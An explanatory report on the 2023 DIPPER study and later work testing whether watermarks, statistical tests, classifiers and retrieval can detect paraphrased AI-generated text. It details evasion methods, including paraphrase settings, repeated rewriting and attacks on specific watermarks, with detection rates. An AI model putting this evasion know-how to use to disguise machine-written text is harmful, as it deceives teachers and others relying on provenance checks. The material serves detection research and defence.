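# The DIPPER paraphrasing study of 2023 and the limits of detecting AI-generated text

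## How AI text was detected in early 2023, and how DIPPER rewrites it

AI text detection is the attempt to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. In March 2023, Krishna, Song and three colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google tested how well it works on paraphrased AI text. For their paper, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, they trained a rewriting model called DIPPER, used it to paraphrase the output of three language models, and counted how many of the rewritten texts five detectors still caught. Most of the counts fell, some nearly to zero, and the researchers proposed that AI companies search a database of their own past outputs instead. The results depend on how each detector works and how often it is allowed to mislabel human writing as AI, so the common summary "paraphrasing defeats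 detection" is too broad.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by mid-December Kahn (2022), in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, was asking in Fortune whether the college essay would survive. On 2 January 2023 Edward Tian, a 22-year-old student at Princeton, put a detector called GPTZero online. More than 30,000 people tried it within a week, and the app crashed, according to Alabama Public Radio's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay* (2023). OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January. By July the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin was reporting that it had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). An obvious way for a student to get past such a tool was to have a second model reword the essay. Krishna and colleagues call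 this a paraphrase attack, and at the time it was unclear how well any detector would withstand it.

### The green-list watermark

In early 2023, detectors relied on watermarks, statistical tests or trained classifiers. Watermarking needs the AI company's cooperation because the company plants a statistical pattern in the text as the model writes it. Statistical tests and classifiers work on unmarked text.

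A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually 50,000 or more of them. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark in the DIPPER study, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, had published two months earlier, tilts that draw:

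1. Take the token just written and put it through a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any input into a random-looking number. Use the number to start a random number generator.
2. Let the generator split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is γ, by default one half.
3. Add a constant, by default 2, to the score of every green token.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities, draw the next token, and go back to the first step with that token, which produces a fresh split.

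If every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, the boost would raise the chance of the next one being green from 50% to about 88%. If one token is far more likely than the rest, the boost changes almost nothing. This is deliberate, because a harsher version that banned red tokens outright could prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The softer version leaves such near-certain words alone and affects word choice where several words would do equally well. As a result, predictable text, such as a line of computer code or a passage the model has memorised, carries a weak watermark or none.

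To look for the mark, a checker needs the hash function and the model's way of cutting text into tokens, but not the model itself. The checker rebuilds the lists token by token and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who knows nothing of the lists will land on green tokens at a rate of γ, so the test asks how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the count, or how much it typically varies by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a human writer should produce about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the checker counts 150, then z = 50 / √50, or about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which here means 129 green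 tokens or more. That threshold should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts. Shorter texts are much harder to flag, because the same three-quarters share of green tokens in a text of 20 tokens gives a z of only 2.2.

In their own test, 200-token passages from the watermarked model averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, where the model was reciting memorized text or filling in a template.

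The watermark survives some editing. Each token is on a list and also determines the next list, so changing one token can eliminate two green ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text, every token green, in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way. That leaves 600 green tokens and a z of 6.3, still well above the detection threshold. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of its tokens or more. A paraphrase can easily do that without any knowledge of the lists, since it replaces words throughout and the new sequences produce green tokens only about as often as chance would. In the example that opens the DIPPER paper, a watermarked passage about a herd of unicorns scores 6.3 before rewriting and 1.8 after.

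Kirchenbauer's group had anticipated paraphrasing attacks. They argued in part that attackers would gain little, because paraphrasing with a weaker model would make the text less fluent, and anyone with an equally strong unwatermarked model wouldn't need the watermarked one. This argument assumes that rewriting a text takes about as much skill as composing it, and DIPPER in effect tested that assumption.

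*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) still treats this scheme as one of three representative watermark families, in a version that hashes several previous tokens with a secret key. Kirchenbauer's paper had already described such a private mode and its drawback. Hashing more tokens makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out, but it also makes the watermark more fragile. With five tokens in the hash, changing a single word scrambles the lists for the next five positions.

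### DetectGPT, the classifiers and two odd ones out

The statistical test in the study was DetectGPT (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023). A language model can compute how likely it would have been to write a given passage. Text the model wrote tends to sit near a local peak of that likelihood, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Human text is not near such a peak, so a small change may raise or lower its likelihood.

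The procedure follows from this. A second, general-purpose model blanks out two-word stretches of the passage until about 15% of the words are gone, and fills the gaps with its own guesses. It does this many times over; the main demonstration used 100 altered versions. The suspected source model then computes the log probability of the original and of each altered version, and the test takes the difference:

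d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(altered x)

The detector divides the gap between the original score and the average altered score by the spread of the altered scores, then compares the result with a cutoff. A large positive result suggests that the model wrote the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a later method built on the same idea, describes its predecessor in three steps: perturb, score and compare. The test needs neither a trained classifier nor a watermark. But in its standard form it needs the suspected model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not offer for ChatGPT. Paraphrasing weakens the test because the new wording comes from another model, and there is no particular reason to expect the first model to score it higher than slightly altered versions.

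To build a classifier, the developer instead collects human and AI texts and trains a model to tell them apart, without specifying how they differ. The study used OpenAI's classifier as its example. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a language model trained on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, with the AI texts coming from a range of models by OpenAI and others. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. It was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, and OpenAI warned that people could edit AI text to evade it. The company withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy. One of the study's five detectors was therefore already weak before DIPPER paraphrased any text, and any drop in its score should be interpreted in light of that weakness.

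GPTZero's code was closed, so outsiders could submit text and get a verdict but could not see how the tool reached it. Krishna and colleagues group it with the statistical tests. Smithsonian Magazine reported at GPTZero's launch that it relied on "perplexity", a measure of how complex the wording is, and "burstiness", a measure of how much the writing varies from sentence to sentence. University of Toronto's *Finding ChatGPT* put the start-up's funding at US$3.5 million.

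The fifth detector, *RankGen* (2022), comes from earlier work by three of the DIPPER researchers. It scores how well a continuation fits the text before it, and was built to help other models write better, not to detect AI text. The team included it on the hunch that a model trained to recognise good continuations might also recognise machine-written ones. Its results are a poor guide to the detectors that people actually used.

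### Why the study fixed the false positive rate

Each of these methods gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which text is labeled AI-generated. A lower cutoff catches more AI text but also mislabels more human text. Researchers often avoid the choice by reporting AUROC, as Mitchell and colleagues do, which averages performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the chance that a randomly picked AI text scores higher than a randomly picked human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

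The average includes results at cutoffs nobody could use, such as one at which a third of honest students would be falsely accused. Krishna and colleagues therefore set each detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 1% of a set of human-written texts, a false positive rate of 1%. They then reported the detection rate, the share of AI texts the detector caught at that cutoff. The human texts were Wikipedia passages for one task and Reddit answers for the other, about 3,000 of each. As a check, the team also set the cutoff using a random half of the human texts, and the false positive rate on the other half was between 0.8% and 1.2%.

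In Mitchell's experiments, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Krishna's team found that, at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70.3% of that model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, even before any paraphrasing. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a high AUROC, which averages over all false positive rates, can hide a much lower detection rate when few false positives are allowed.

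At a 1% false positive rate, a detector will wrongly accuse about 10 of every 1,000 students who hand in honest essays. If all of Turnitin's 65 million essays had been honest, the same rate would have produced 650,000 false flags. Krishna and colleagues think 1% is probably too high for real use.

The 1% setting is lenient for the watermark. By the formula above, it corresponds to a z of about 2.3, or 117 green tokens out of 200. The recommended threshold of 4 requires 129 and allows about 1/300 as many false accusations. A watermark detector set up as its inventors advised would therefore miss some of the paraphrased texts that the DIPPER study counts as caught.

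### How DIPPER rewrites

DIPPER, short for "discourse paraphraser", is a research tool that rewrites text by a controlled amount, so that the team could see how detection changes as the wording moves further from the original. It is an 11-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning T5-XXL, a general text-to-text model from Google, on literature.

Training a paraphraser requires many pairs of passages that say the same thing in different words. Novels that have been translated into English more than once, such as *Candide*, provide these pairs because each translator words the same paragraph differently. To study machine translation, Thai, Karpinska and colleagues (2022) had collected 121,385 paragraphs from 118 novels in 19 languages, each with at least two human translations into English, for *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*.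 Krishna's team drew 6.3 million training pairs from this collection, since one paragraph can yield many different runs of sentences.

The paper uses two English translations of a paragraph from the French novel *The Nun* as an example. One translator wrote "My soul was in some measure comforted", and the other wrote "My soul was somewhat relieved." The second translator also split a long sentence in two, so that version has five sentences instead of four. Turning the two translations into a training example takes four steps.

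A program first aligns the sentences by similarity of meaning, so that the first translator's third sentence matches the other's third and fourth together. It then picks an aligned passage, in this case the first translator's second and third sentences and the other's three corresponding sentences, and shuffles those three. Translators mostly keep the author's order, so without the shuffle the model would have little chance to learn reordering. Finally, the program measures how much the two versions differ and records the result as two codes.

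The L code, for lexical diversity, reflects how many words the two sides do not share. The O code, for order diversity, comes from Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares the order of the shared words on each side. Both codes run from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, and an L of 20 means that roughly a fifth of the words differ. The example from *The Nun* has an L of 40 and an O of 60.

DIPPER then receives the codes, the shuffled sentences between two markers, and the first translator's text from just before and just after the gap. From these, it has to produce the first translator's two sentences. After millions of such exercises, the model can take a new text and a pair of numbers and change the text by about the amount requested. In the attack experiments, the team set L to 20, 40 or 60 without changing the order, and added one stronger setting, "60L,60O", that changed both the wording and the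 order.

Earlier paraphrasers mostly worked on single sentences. The team surveyed 25 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found three whose models could handle more than one sentence, and none whose models merged or split sentences or used the surrounding text when rewriting. This matters for a 300-token answer because sentences rewritten in isolation tend to leave it unclear who "he" is or repeat what the previous sentence covered. To test whether context helped, the researchers trained a second DIPPER without it. At the strongest setting, GPT-3.5 assigned a higher probability, used as a measure of naturalness, to the full model's text 71% of the time. Within the context-free model, rewriting three sentences at a time beat rewriting one at a time in 83% of cases. Both figures come from a language model rather than from readers, but they suggest that working with more of the text at once helps.

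Any test of a watermark must also use a different model for paraphrasing than the watermarked one. If the watermarked model did the rewriting, its new tokens would be sampled with the same bias, and the paraphrase would carry a fresh watermark. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that using a separate model opens their study to an objection. Once DIPPER has rewritten a passage, DIPPER wrote it, so a detector built to recognise GPT-2's text arguably should not flag it. They answer that a detector has to withstand edits to be useful in practice, especially because the detectors not tied to a particular model did so badly even on untouched text. A teacher who wants to know whether a student did the work will probably agree with them, while someone who wants to know which company's model produced a text may not.

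## What paraphrasing did to each detector, and what later tests found

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased text from three language models: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion) and text-davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Each model continued Wikipedia passages from their first two sentences and answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why almost all boats are white. The questions dated from the second half of 2021, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the posted answers.

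The texts were 300 tokens long, or about 225 words. DIPPER rewrote them three sentences at a time, and the team then cut the original, the paraphrase and the matching human text to the same number of words. They paraphrased each text only once. Someone with access to the detector could generate several paraphrases and keep one that evaded it, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

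### The attack results

The table gives the percentage of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia continuations that each detector caught, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Before paraphrasing | 20L | 60L | 60L,60O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 | 97.1 | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 28.7 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
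| RankGen | 13.5 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 28.5 |

A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 1% of them. At DIPPER's strongest setting, GPTZero did no better than that, while the watermark still caught more than half. When DIPPER changed about a fifth of the words, the watermark caught nearly all the texts. DetectGPT's fall from 70.3% to 4.6%, which Krishna's team reported in their abstract, is the steepest in the table. GPTZero's fall means much less, because it had missed 86% of the texts before DIPPER paraphrased them.

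The same weakness is clearer in the other models' texts. DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of OPT-13B's unaltered Wikipedia continuations. It caught almost none of GPT-3.5's texts at a 1% false positive rate, so the researchers raised the rate to 20%. DetectGPT then caught 26.5% of the Wikipedia texts before paraphrasing and 4.5% after. Flagging texts at random would have caught 20%, so DetectGPT was only slightly better than chance before paraphrasing, and afterward it flagged human text more often than AI text. Only OpenAI could have watermarked GPT-3.5's output, so the study has no watermark results for the most capable model it tested.

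In some conditions, paraphrasing barely changed the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier. On GPT-3.5's long answers, it caught 40.5% before paraphrasing and 38.1% at 60L,60O, and its rate rose slightly, to 43.1%, at the two mildest settings. On the same model's Wikipedia texts, the rate fell by about half, from 30.0% to 15.6%. The effect of paraphrasing evidently depends on the kind of text as well as on the detector.

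RankGen's detection rate rose with every increase in paraphrasing. The team attributes this to the paraphrases fitting their prompts slightly worse than the originals did. This makes RankGen a poor detector, but it also suggests that paraphrasing lowered the text's quality somewhat.

The watermark and DetectGPT lost the most percentage points. Both are designed to detect the output of one particular model, so the objection that DIPPER, not GPT2-XL, wrote the final text applies to them. It does not apply to OpenAI's classifier or GPTZero, which were meant to detect AI text from any source.

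### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

A paraphraser can easily evade a detector if it is free to change what the text says, so the team also checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They used P-SP, a model that represents a text by averaging vectors for its pieces and then scores how similar two texts are. Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book score 0.09 on average, and pairs of human translations of the same paragraph score 0.76, which the researchers used as their threshold. At 60L,60O, 94.3% of the paraphrases of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia texts and 88.4% of the paraphrases of GPT-3.5's met it.

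These figures are shares of texts above a similarity threshold, not similarity scores, and the threshold allows as much difference in meaning as there is between two literary translators' versions of the same passage. P-SP also works by averaging, so putting the same words in a different order leaves its result almost unchanged. This makes it poorly suited to measuring harm from the reordering that the 60O setting adds.

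As a second check, the team hired three native English-speaking teachers and editors to compare 60 originals with their paraphrases, 20 at each of 20L, 40L and 60L. A rating of 5 meant that the paraphrase preserved the meaning, 4 that it preserved most of the information but differed in minor factual details, and 3 that it differed in significant ways. About 81% of all ratings were 4 or 5. The share was 95% at 20L, 78% at 40L and 70% at 60L. Only 28% of the ratings at 60L were 5. All three raters gave the same rating to 28.3% of the pairs and were one point apart on another 60%.

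According to the comments, at high settings DIPPER tended to change invented names, such as the "Homing Attack" in a passage about a video game, and sometimes dropped important content. A student could fix these faults by hand, but someone generating thousands of articles probably would not.

The human raters saw no paraphrases from the 60L,60O setting that produced the headline figures, because the team kept the order code at 0 throughout the human study to save money. The strongest setting they rated was 60L, at which DetectGPT caught 8.7% of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia texts and the watermark detector caught 68.9%. DetectGPT's detection rate therefore collapsed even on the kind of paraphrase that people checked. P-SP scores are the only evidence that the paraphrases behind the watermark's lowest figure, 57.2%, kept their meaning.

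### Longer texts and repeated paraphrasing

In June 2023 the inventors of the green-list watermark, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, responded with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They argued that researchers should measure how much text a detector needs, rather than its detection rate at one fixed length. A paraphrase nearly always reuses some names, long words and phrases from the original. These reused runs of tokens keep their part of the watermark, so the paraphrase still has slightly more green tokens than chance would produce.

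With half the vocabulary on the green list, the z formula simplifies to

z = 2(p − 0.5)√T

where p is the green share and T the number of tokens. Suppose a paraphrase leaves 60% of tokens green. In 200 tokens that means 120 green where chance would give 100, and z is about 2.8, below the recommended threshold of 4. In 800 tokens it means 480 where chance would give 400, and z is about 5.7. The surplus grows in proportion to the length, but the chance variation grows only with its square root, so the evidence builds up. At 60% green, a text reaches the threshold at 400 tokens. At 55% it takes 1,600.

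To test this on people, Kirchenbauer's team gave watermarked answers to 14 graduate students and asked them to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and the length. The best performers could win one of three $100 gift certificates. The students paraphrased well, and better than the machines at weakening the watermark, but on average the detector still found it after about 800 tokens, or 600 words. The false positive rate in that test was 1 in 100,000, far stricter than the DIPPER study's 1%. (Their green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, so the worked numbers above illustrate the principle and do not reproduce the experiment.)

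Machine paraphrases left more of the watermark in place. After DIPPER or GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. Because these are AUROC figures, they are less reassuring than the human study's results. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise long inputs, sometimes cutting them by more than half, which removed some of the watermark evidence as well as diluting the rest.

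The length argument holds only if some surplus of green tokens remains, and repeated paraphrasing reduces that surplus. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, ran watermarked passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphraser up to five times. They report that the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. In one of their experiments, on text from OPT-13B, a single round of DIPPER lowered the rate only from 99.8% to 80.7%.

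Krishna's team had not tried paraphrasing text repeatedly because they expected it to change the meaning too much, but the change turned out to be modest. Paid raters gave a 4 or 5 for preserving content to 70.2% of DIPPER's first-round paraphrases and 61.4% of its fifth-round ones. A question-answering model given the fifth-round paraphrases answered 95.5% of questions correctly, compared with 97% before paraphrasing.

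Detection after repeated paraphrasing requires much longer texts, according to a rough calculation. If only 9.7% of 300-token texts exceed the 1% cutoff, a z of about 2.3, a typical text has a z of about 1. A text with the same small surplus would need about 1,500 tokens (1,100 words) for the detector to have an even chance of catching it, and about 4,500 (3,400 words) to reach a z of 4. Longer texts are still easier to detect, but an ordinary essay may no longer be long enough.

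### Watermarks designed after the study

Several groups tried to build watermarks that paraphrasing would not disturb. One approach uses the same green list at every position, so that changing a word affects only that word. Another, called SIR, computes the list from the meaning of the preceding text, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and so should keep the lists. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the best-known later design, chooses each token through a kind of tournament among candidates.

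*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten watermarks, including these three and the original green-list scheme, under the same conditions. The table shows their detection rates, in percent, at a 1% false positive rate on text from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The two DIPPER columns are for lexical settings of 20 and 40, and the last column is for text machine-translated into French and back.

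| Watermark | Unaltered | DIPPER 20 | DIPPER 40 | Via French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original green list | 99.3 | 66.7 | 48.5 | 22.2 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 23.2 |
| Fixed green list | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.7 | 92.1 |
| SIR | 97.8 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing weakened detection of SynthID-Text about as much as it did for the 2023 scheme. SIR, which was designed to resist paraphrasing, did worse than either. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, found the same ordering on another model with 200-token texts. DIPPER at 60L lowered the fixed list's detection rate from 99.3% to 62.8%, and SIR's from 93.3% to 24.0%. They also found that on text unlike SIR's training data, SIR's lists varied much less with meaning than its designers intended.

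The fixed list is less promising than it looks, because a list that never changes is the easiest for an outsider to work out. Rastogi and Pruthi's attack exploited this and brought detection of both watermarks below 10%.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer also worked on *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), which adds a watermark after the model has finished writing. The method uses a secret table to choose words based on the text's meaning, and a second model works them in, adding about 12 for every 100 words of the original. The detector derives the word list again from the suspect text and counts how many of the words, or close synonyms, appear. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased watermarked GPT-4 text sentence by sentence, detection fell from 99.4% to 59.4% on Wikipedia continuations and to 65% on long answers. Most of the eight rival watermarks did worse. However, the inserted words tend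 to make the text longer, and the team found that all the relatively robust watermarks, including PostMark, made texts less factually accurate.

In their comparison, the original green-list watermark kept a detection rate of 74.8% after paraphrasing on text from the plain version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, and 21.6% on text from the version tuned to follow instructions. Tuning makes a model's word choice more predictable, which weakens the watermark. The DIPPER study attacked watermarked text only from GPT2-XL and OPT-13B, which had no such tuning. The 57.2% detection rate it found after paraphrasing therefore probably overstates how well the watermark would do on a chatbot's answers.

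By 2023, general chat models were already at least as damaging to detection as DIPPER. In the OPT-13B experiment by Sadasivan and colleagues, one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER left 80.7% of texts detectable, while one round with Llama-2-7B-Chat left 54.6%. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports on two watermarks for models whose weights anyone can download. One rewrite by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, cut detection to 25% for one watermark and 32% for the other, and three rewrites cut it to 12% and 17%.

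The newest paraphraser in these tests is GPT-5.6 Luna. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase text carrying their own green-list watermark or one of several others. Their detector caught 99.4% of unaltered 200-token watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. After paraphrasing by either model, it caught fewer than 10%, even at a false positive rate of 1%, and none of the other watermarks stayed reliably detectable. For one of them, which uses a neural network as its detector, the detection rate after Luna's paraphrasing fell towards zero as the texts got longer. The study did not test SynthID-Text.

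Two other 2026 papers tested SynthID-Text and got very different results. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most effective attack, an older paraphraser called Pegasus, removed the mark from only 14% of texts. A mark counted as removed if SynthID's own score fell below 0.5, rather than below the cutoff for a 1% false positive rate. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, found that paraphrasing eliminated 58 of 59 detections. But they used an open-source version of SynthID, not Google's, and it recognised only 6 of 30 texts before any paraphrasing, so their result is weak evidence of how a working detector would perform. Liang's comparison, in which SynthID-Text performed on par with the green list, remains the better guide.

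### Detectors of unmarked text, and human readers

Some newer detectors that need no watermark are much better at identifying text paraphrased by DIPPER than those of early 2023. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tested seven detectors on a mixture of human text, paraphrased human text and paraphrased AI text. When DIPPER had paraphrased the AI text, RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser, had an AUROC of 0.99 on scientific abstracts and 0.92 on film reviews. Binoculars, a statistical test from 2024, scored 0.92 and 0.91, and Fast-DetectGPT, the successor to DetectGPT, scored 0.83 and 0.74.

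The same detectors did far worse on Reddit comments paraphrased by small chat models. Binoculars' AUROC fell to 0.77, Fast-DetectGPT's to 0.66 and RADAR's to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Both the type of text and the paraphraser had changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The task was also harder than the DIPPER study's, because a detector had to treat a person's text as human even after a model had reworded it. The researchers also trained a model to turn paraphrases back into something like the original wording before detection, which raised Binoculars to 0.89 on the Reddit comments. These AUROC figures don't show how many AI texts the detectors would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

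Two of the DIPPER researchers, Karpinska and Iyyer, later worked with Jenna Russell to test how well people detect AI-generated text. They hired readers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. They found that people who often used language models for their own writing were very good at this without any training (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*). The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong on only one article. These readers outperformed most of the commercial and open-source detectors in the study, even when the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" to disguise their origin.

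The readers relied heavily on telltale words, which a paraphraser can replace, but they also noticed more complex features of the writing that automatic detectors have trouble assessing. Using five experienced readers per article is expensive, however, and 300 articles are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Even if people had written all 300 and the readers had made no mistakes, the actual false positive rate could still have been as high as the DIPPER study's 1%.

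## Searching a database of past outputs

Paraphrasing changes the wording that watermarks and statistical tests depend on but keeps most of the content. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed that the company running a model store everything the model writes and check suspect texts against that record. They call this method retrieval, and the record-keeping part of it is called logging in European Union documents. A retrieval detector checks whether the company's model has already produced something very similar to the suspect text, rather than whether the text reads like a machine's work.

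### How the search works

1. The provider stores every text its model produces, along with an encoded version, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text's content.
2. When someone submits a candidate text, the software encodes it in the same way.
3. The software compares the candidate with every entry in the database and keeps the highest similarity it finds.
4. If that similarity is above a threshold, the service reports that the text is AI-generated.

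In symbols, with y′ for the candidate's vector and yᵢ for the vector of the i-th stored text:

score = max over all i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. Lowering the threshold catches more heavily rewritten text, but it also flags more human-written texts that happen to resemble a stored output. As in the attack experiments, the team set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human-written texts.

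The researchers tried two measures of similarity, P-SP and BM25. P-SP is the model they had also used to check that paraphrases kept their meaning. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25's raw scores have no fixed scale, so the software took the top-ranked text and measured its word overlap with the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

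### Results in small databases

In the main comparison, the database held the 3,000 texts one model had written for one task. The human texts answered the same questions or continued the same articles, so the detector had to distinguish a paraphrase from an independently written text on the same subject. The table gives the percentage of 60L,60O paraphrases that each method caught, next to the best result from the five detectors in the attack experiments.

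| Paraphrased text | BM25 | P-SP | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, long answers | 97.8 | 87.7 | 55.8 (watermark) |
| OPT-13B, long answers | 97.3 | 85.3 | 51.4 (watermark) |
| GPT-3.5, long answers | 96.2 | 85.1 | 38.1 (OpenAI's classifier) |
| GPT2-XL, Wikipedia | 98.0 | 81.5 | 57.2 (watermark) |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 95.3 | 77.7 | 52.8 (watermark) |
| GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | 37.4 | 49.5 | 15.6 (OpenAI's classifier) |

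BM25 did better than P-SP in every row but the last, although P-SP was designed to compare meanings. This is probably because paraphrases keep many names, numbers and technical terms, which BM25 weights heavily, while P-SP's averaging makes texts on the same subject hard to tell apart. When the team pooled the three models' long answers into one database of 9,000, with three answers to each question, P-SP's rate for GPT2-XL dropped from 87.7% to 75.4%, while BM25's dropped only from 97.8% to 95.2%. Adding 43,000 chatbot responses from a public collection to the original 3,000 texts barely affected BM25.

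The abstract reports that retrieval detects "80% to 97%" of paraphrased texts. That range comes from the tests on larger databases described below. It leaves out the 37.4% in the last row, which appears only in an appendix. Retrieval was still the best method on those texts, but it missed most of the strongest paraphrases of output from the most capable model in the study. Even at 60L, without reordering, BM25 caught only 58.8%.

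The appendix doesn't explain the low figure, but the pooled results suggest part of the reason. When the three models' Wikipedia texts shared a database, BM25's rate for GPT2-XL fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, while its rate for GPT-3.5 stayed at 37.4%. This pattern would fit if the human-written passages resembled GPT-3.5's stored texts more than the other models'. Those close matches would raise the threshold, which would lower the other models' rates only when they shared a database with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had probably seen many of the articles in training, so its continuations may have stayed closer to the real ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because even in the shared database BM25 caught twice as many of GPT2-XL's paraphrases as of GPT-3.5's.

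### What happens as the database grows

A database of a few thousand texts is far smaller than a popular chatbot's daily output. For a larger test, Krishna's team used texts they had generated earlier to train RankGen. A version of T5-XXL had written 15 million passages in the style of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works, and another 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. The team paraphrased 2,000 of these passages and used BM25 to search for the originals.

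| Database | 1 million texts | 15 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

Detection gets harder with size because the score is a maximum over all entries. Each new entry is another chance for a human-written text to resemble something in the database. If each entry has the same small probability p of matching a given human text by accident, and the matches are independent, the false positive rate for N entries is

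1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly pN when p is very small.

To keep this at 1% with 15 million entries, p can be at most about 7 in 10 billion. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a service with 5 million queries a day would collect almost 2 billion entries in a year, and at 2 billion p can be at most about 5 in a trillion. These numbers only illustrate the problem, because many real entries cover the same popular topics and so aren't independent. As the database grows, the provider has to keep raising the threshold, so more paraphrases fall below it. Detection probably worsened more on Wikipedia than on Gutenberg because encyclopedia articles on related subjects share much of their vocabulary, while novels have their own characters and places.

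If the detection rate kept falling by the same amount each time the database doubled, it would be around 63% for Wikipedia and 95% for Gutenberg at 2 billion entries. The tests stopped at 15 million entries, far below that size, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

Krishna's team are optimistic that searching would still work with larger databases. They argue that long texts rarely coincide by chance, and that a provider could improve on BM25, a basic method, by training a search model to match paraphrases with their originals, for instance. They also suggest searching only the period in which someone is likely to have generated the text. A teacher could limit the search to the two weeks between setting an essay and collecting it. At 5 million queries a day, that would still leave 70 million entries, nearly five times as many as in the largest test.

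The storage and computing time needed for such a search look manageable. In mid-2023 ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month. Assuming 500 tokens of output per visit, the team calculated that a month's text would fill 5 terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. They searched 15 million entries in one second on a 14-core processor comparable to a MacBook Pro's. At that rate, searching a month of ChatGPT's output would take about 130 seconds, and a provider could divide the work among many machines.

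Testing accuracy at that scale is harder for outsiders. The RankGen data was the largest public collection of AI-generated text that the team knew of. They estimated that generating a billion ChatGPT responses would cost $1 million, at a tenth of a cent each, and would be very slow because OpenAI limits how fast customers can send requests. A provider could run the test on records it already holds.

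### Short, cut and mixed texts

Retrieval works less well on short text. In a database of 2 million outputs, BM25 caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens.

People may also use only part of an output. In a preliminary test by Krishna and colleagues on 2 million Gutenberg-style texts, BM25 caught 98.2% of complete paraphrases but only 86.2% of unaltered excerpts half the length of the original output. The overlap score compares the candidate with the whole stored text, so half of an output scores only about 0.67 even though every word in it matches. BM25 caught 94.7% of texts that joined halves of two different outputs, and 56.1% when both halves came from paraphrased outputs. The claim that retrieval always catches unaltered AI text therefore holds only for complete outputs.

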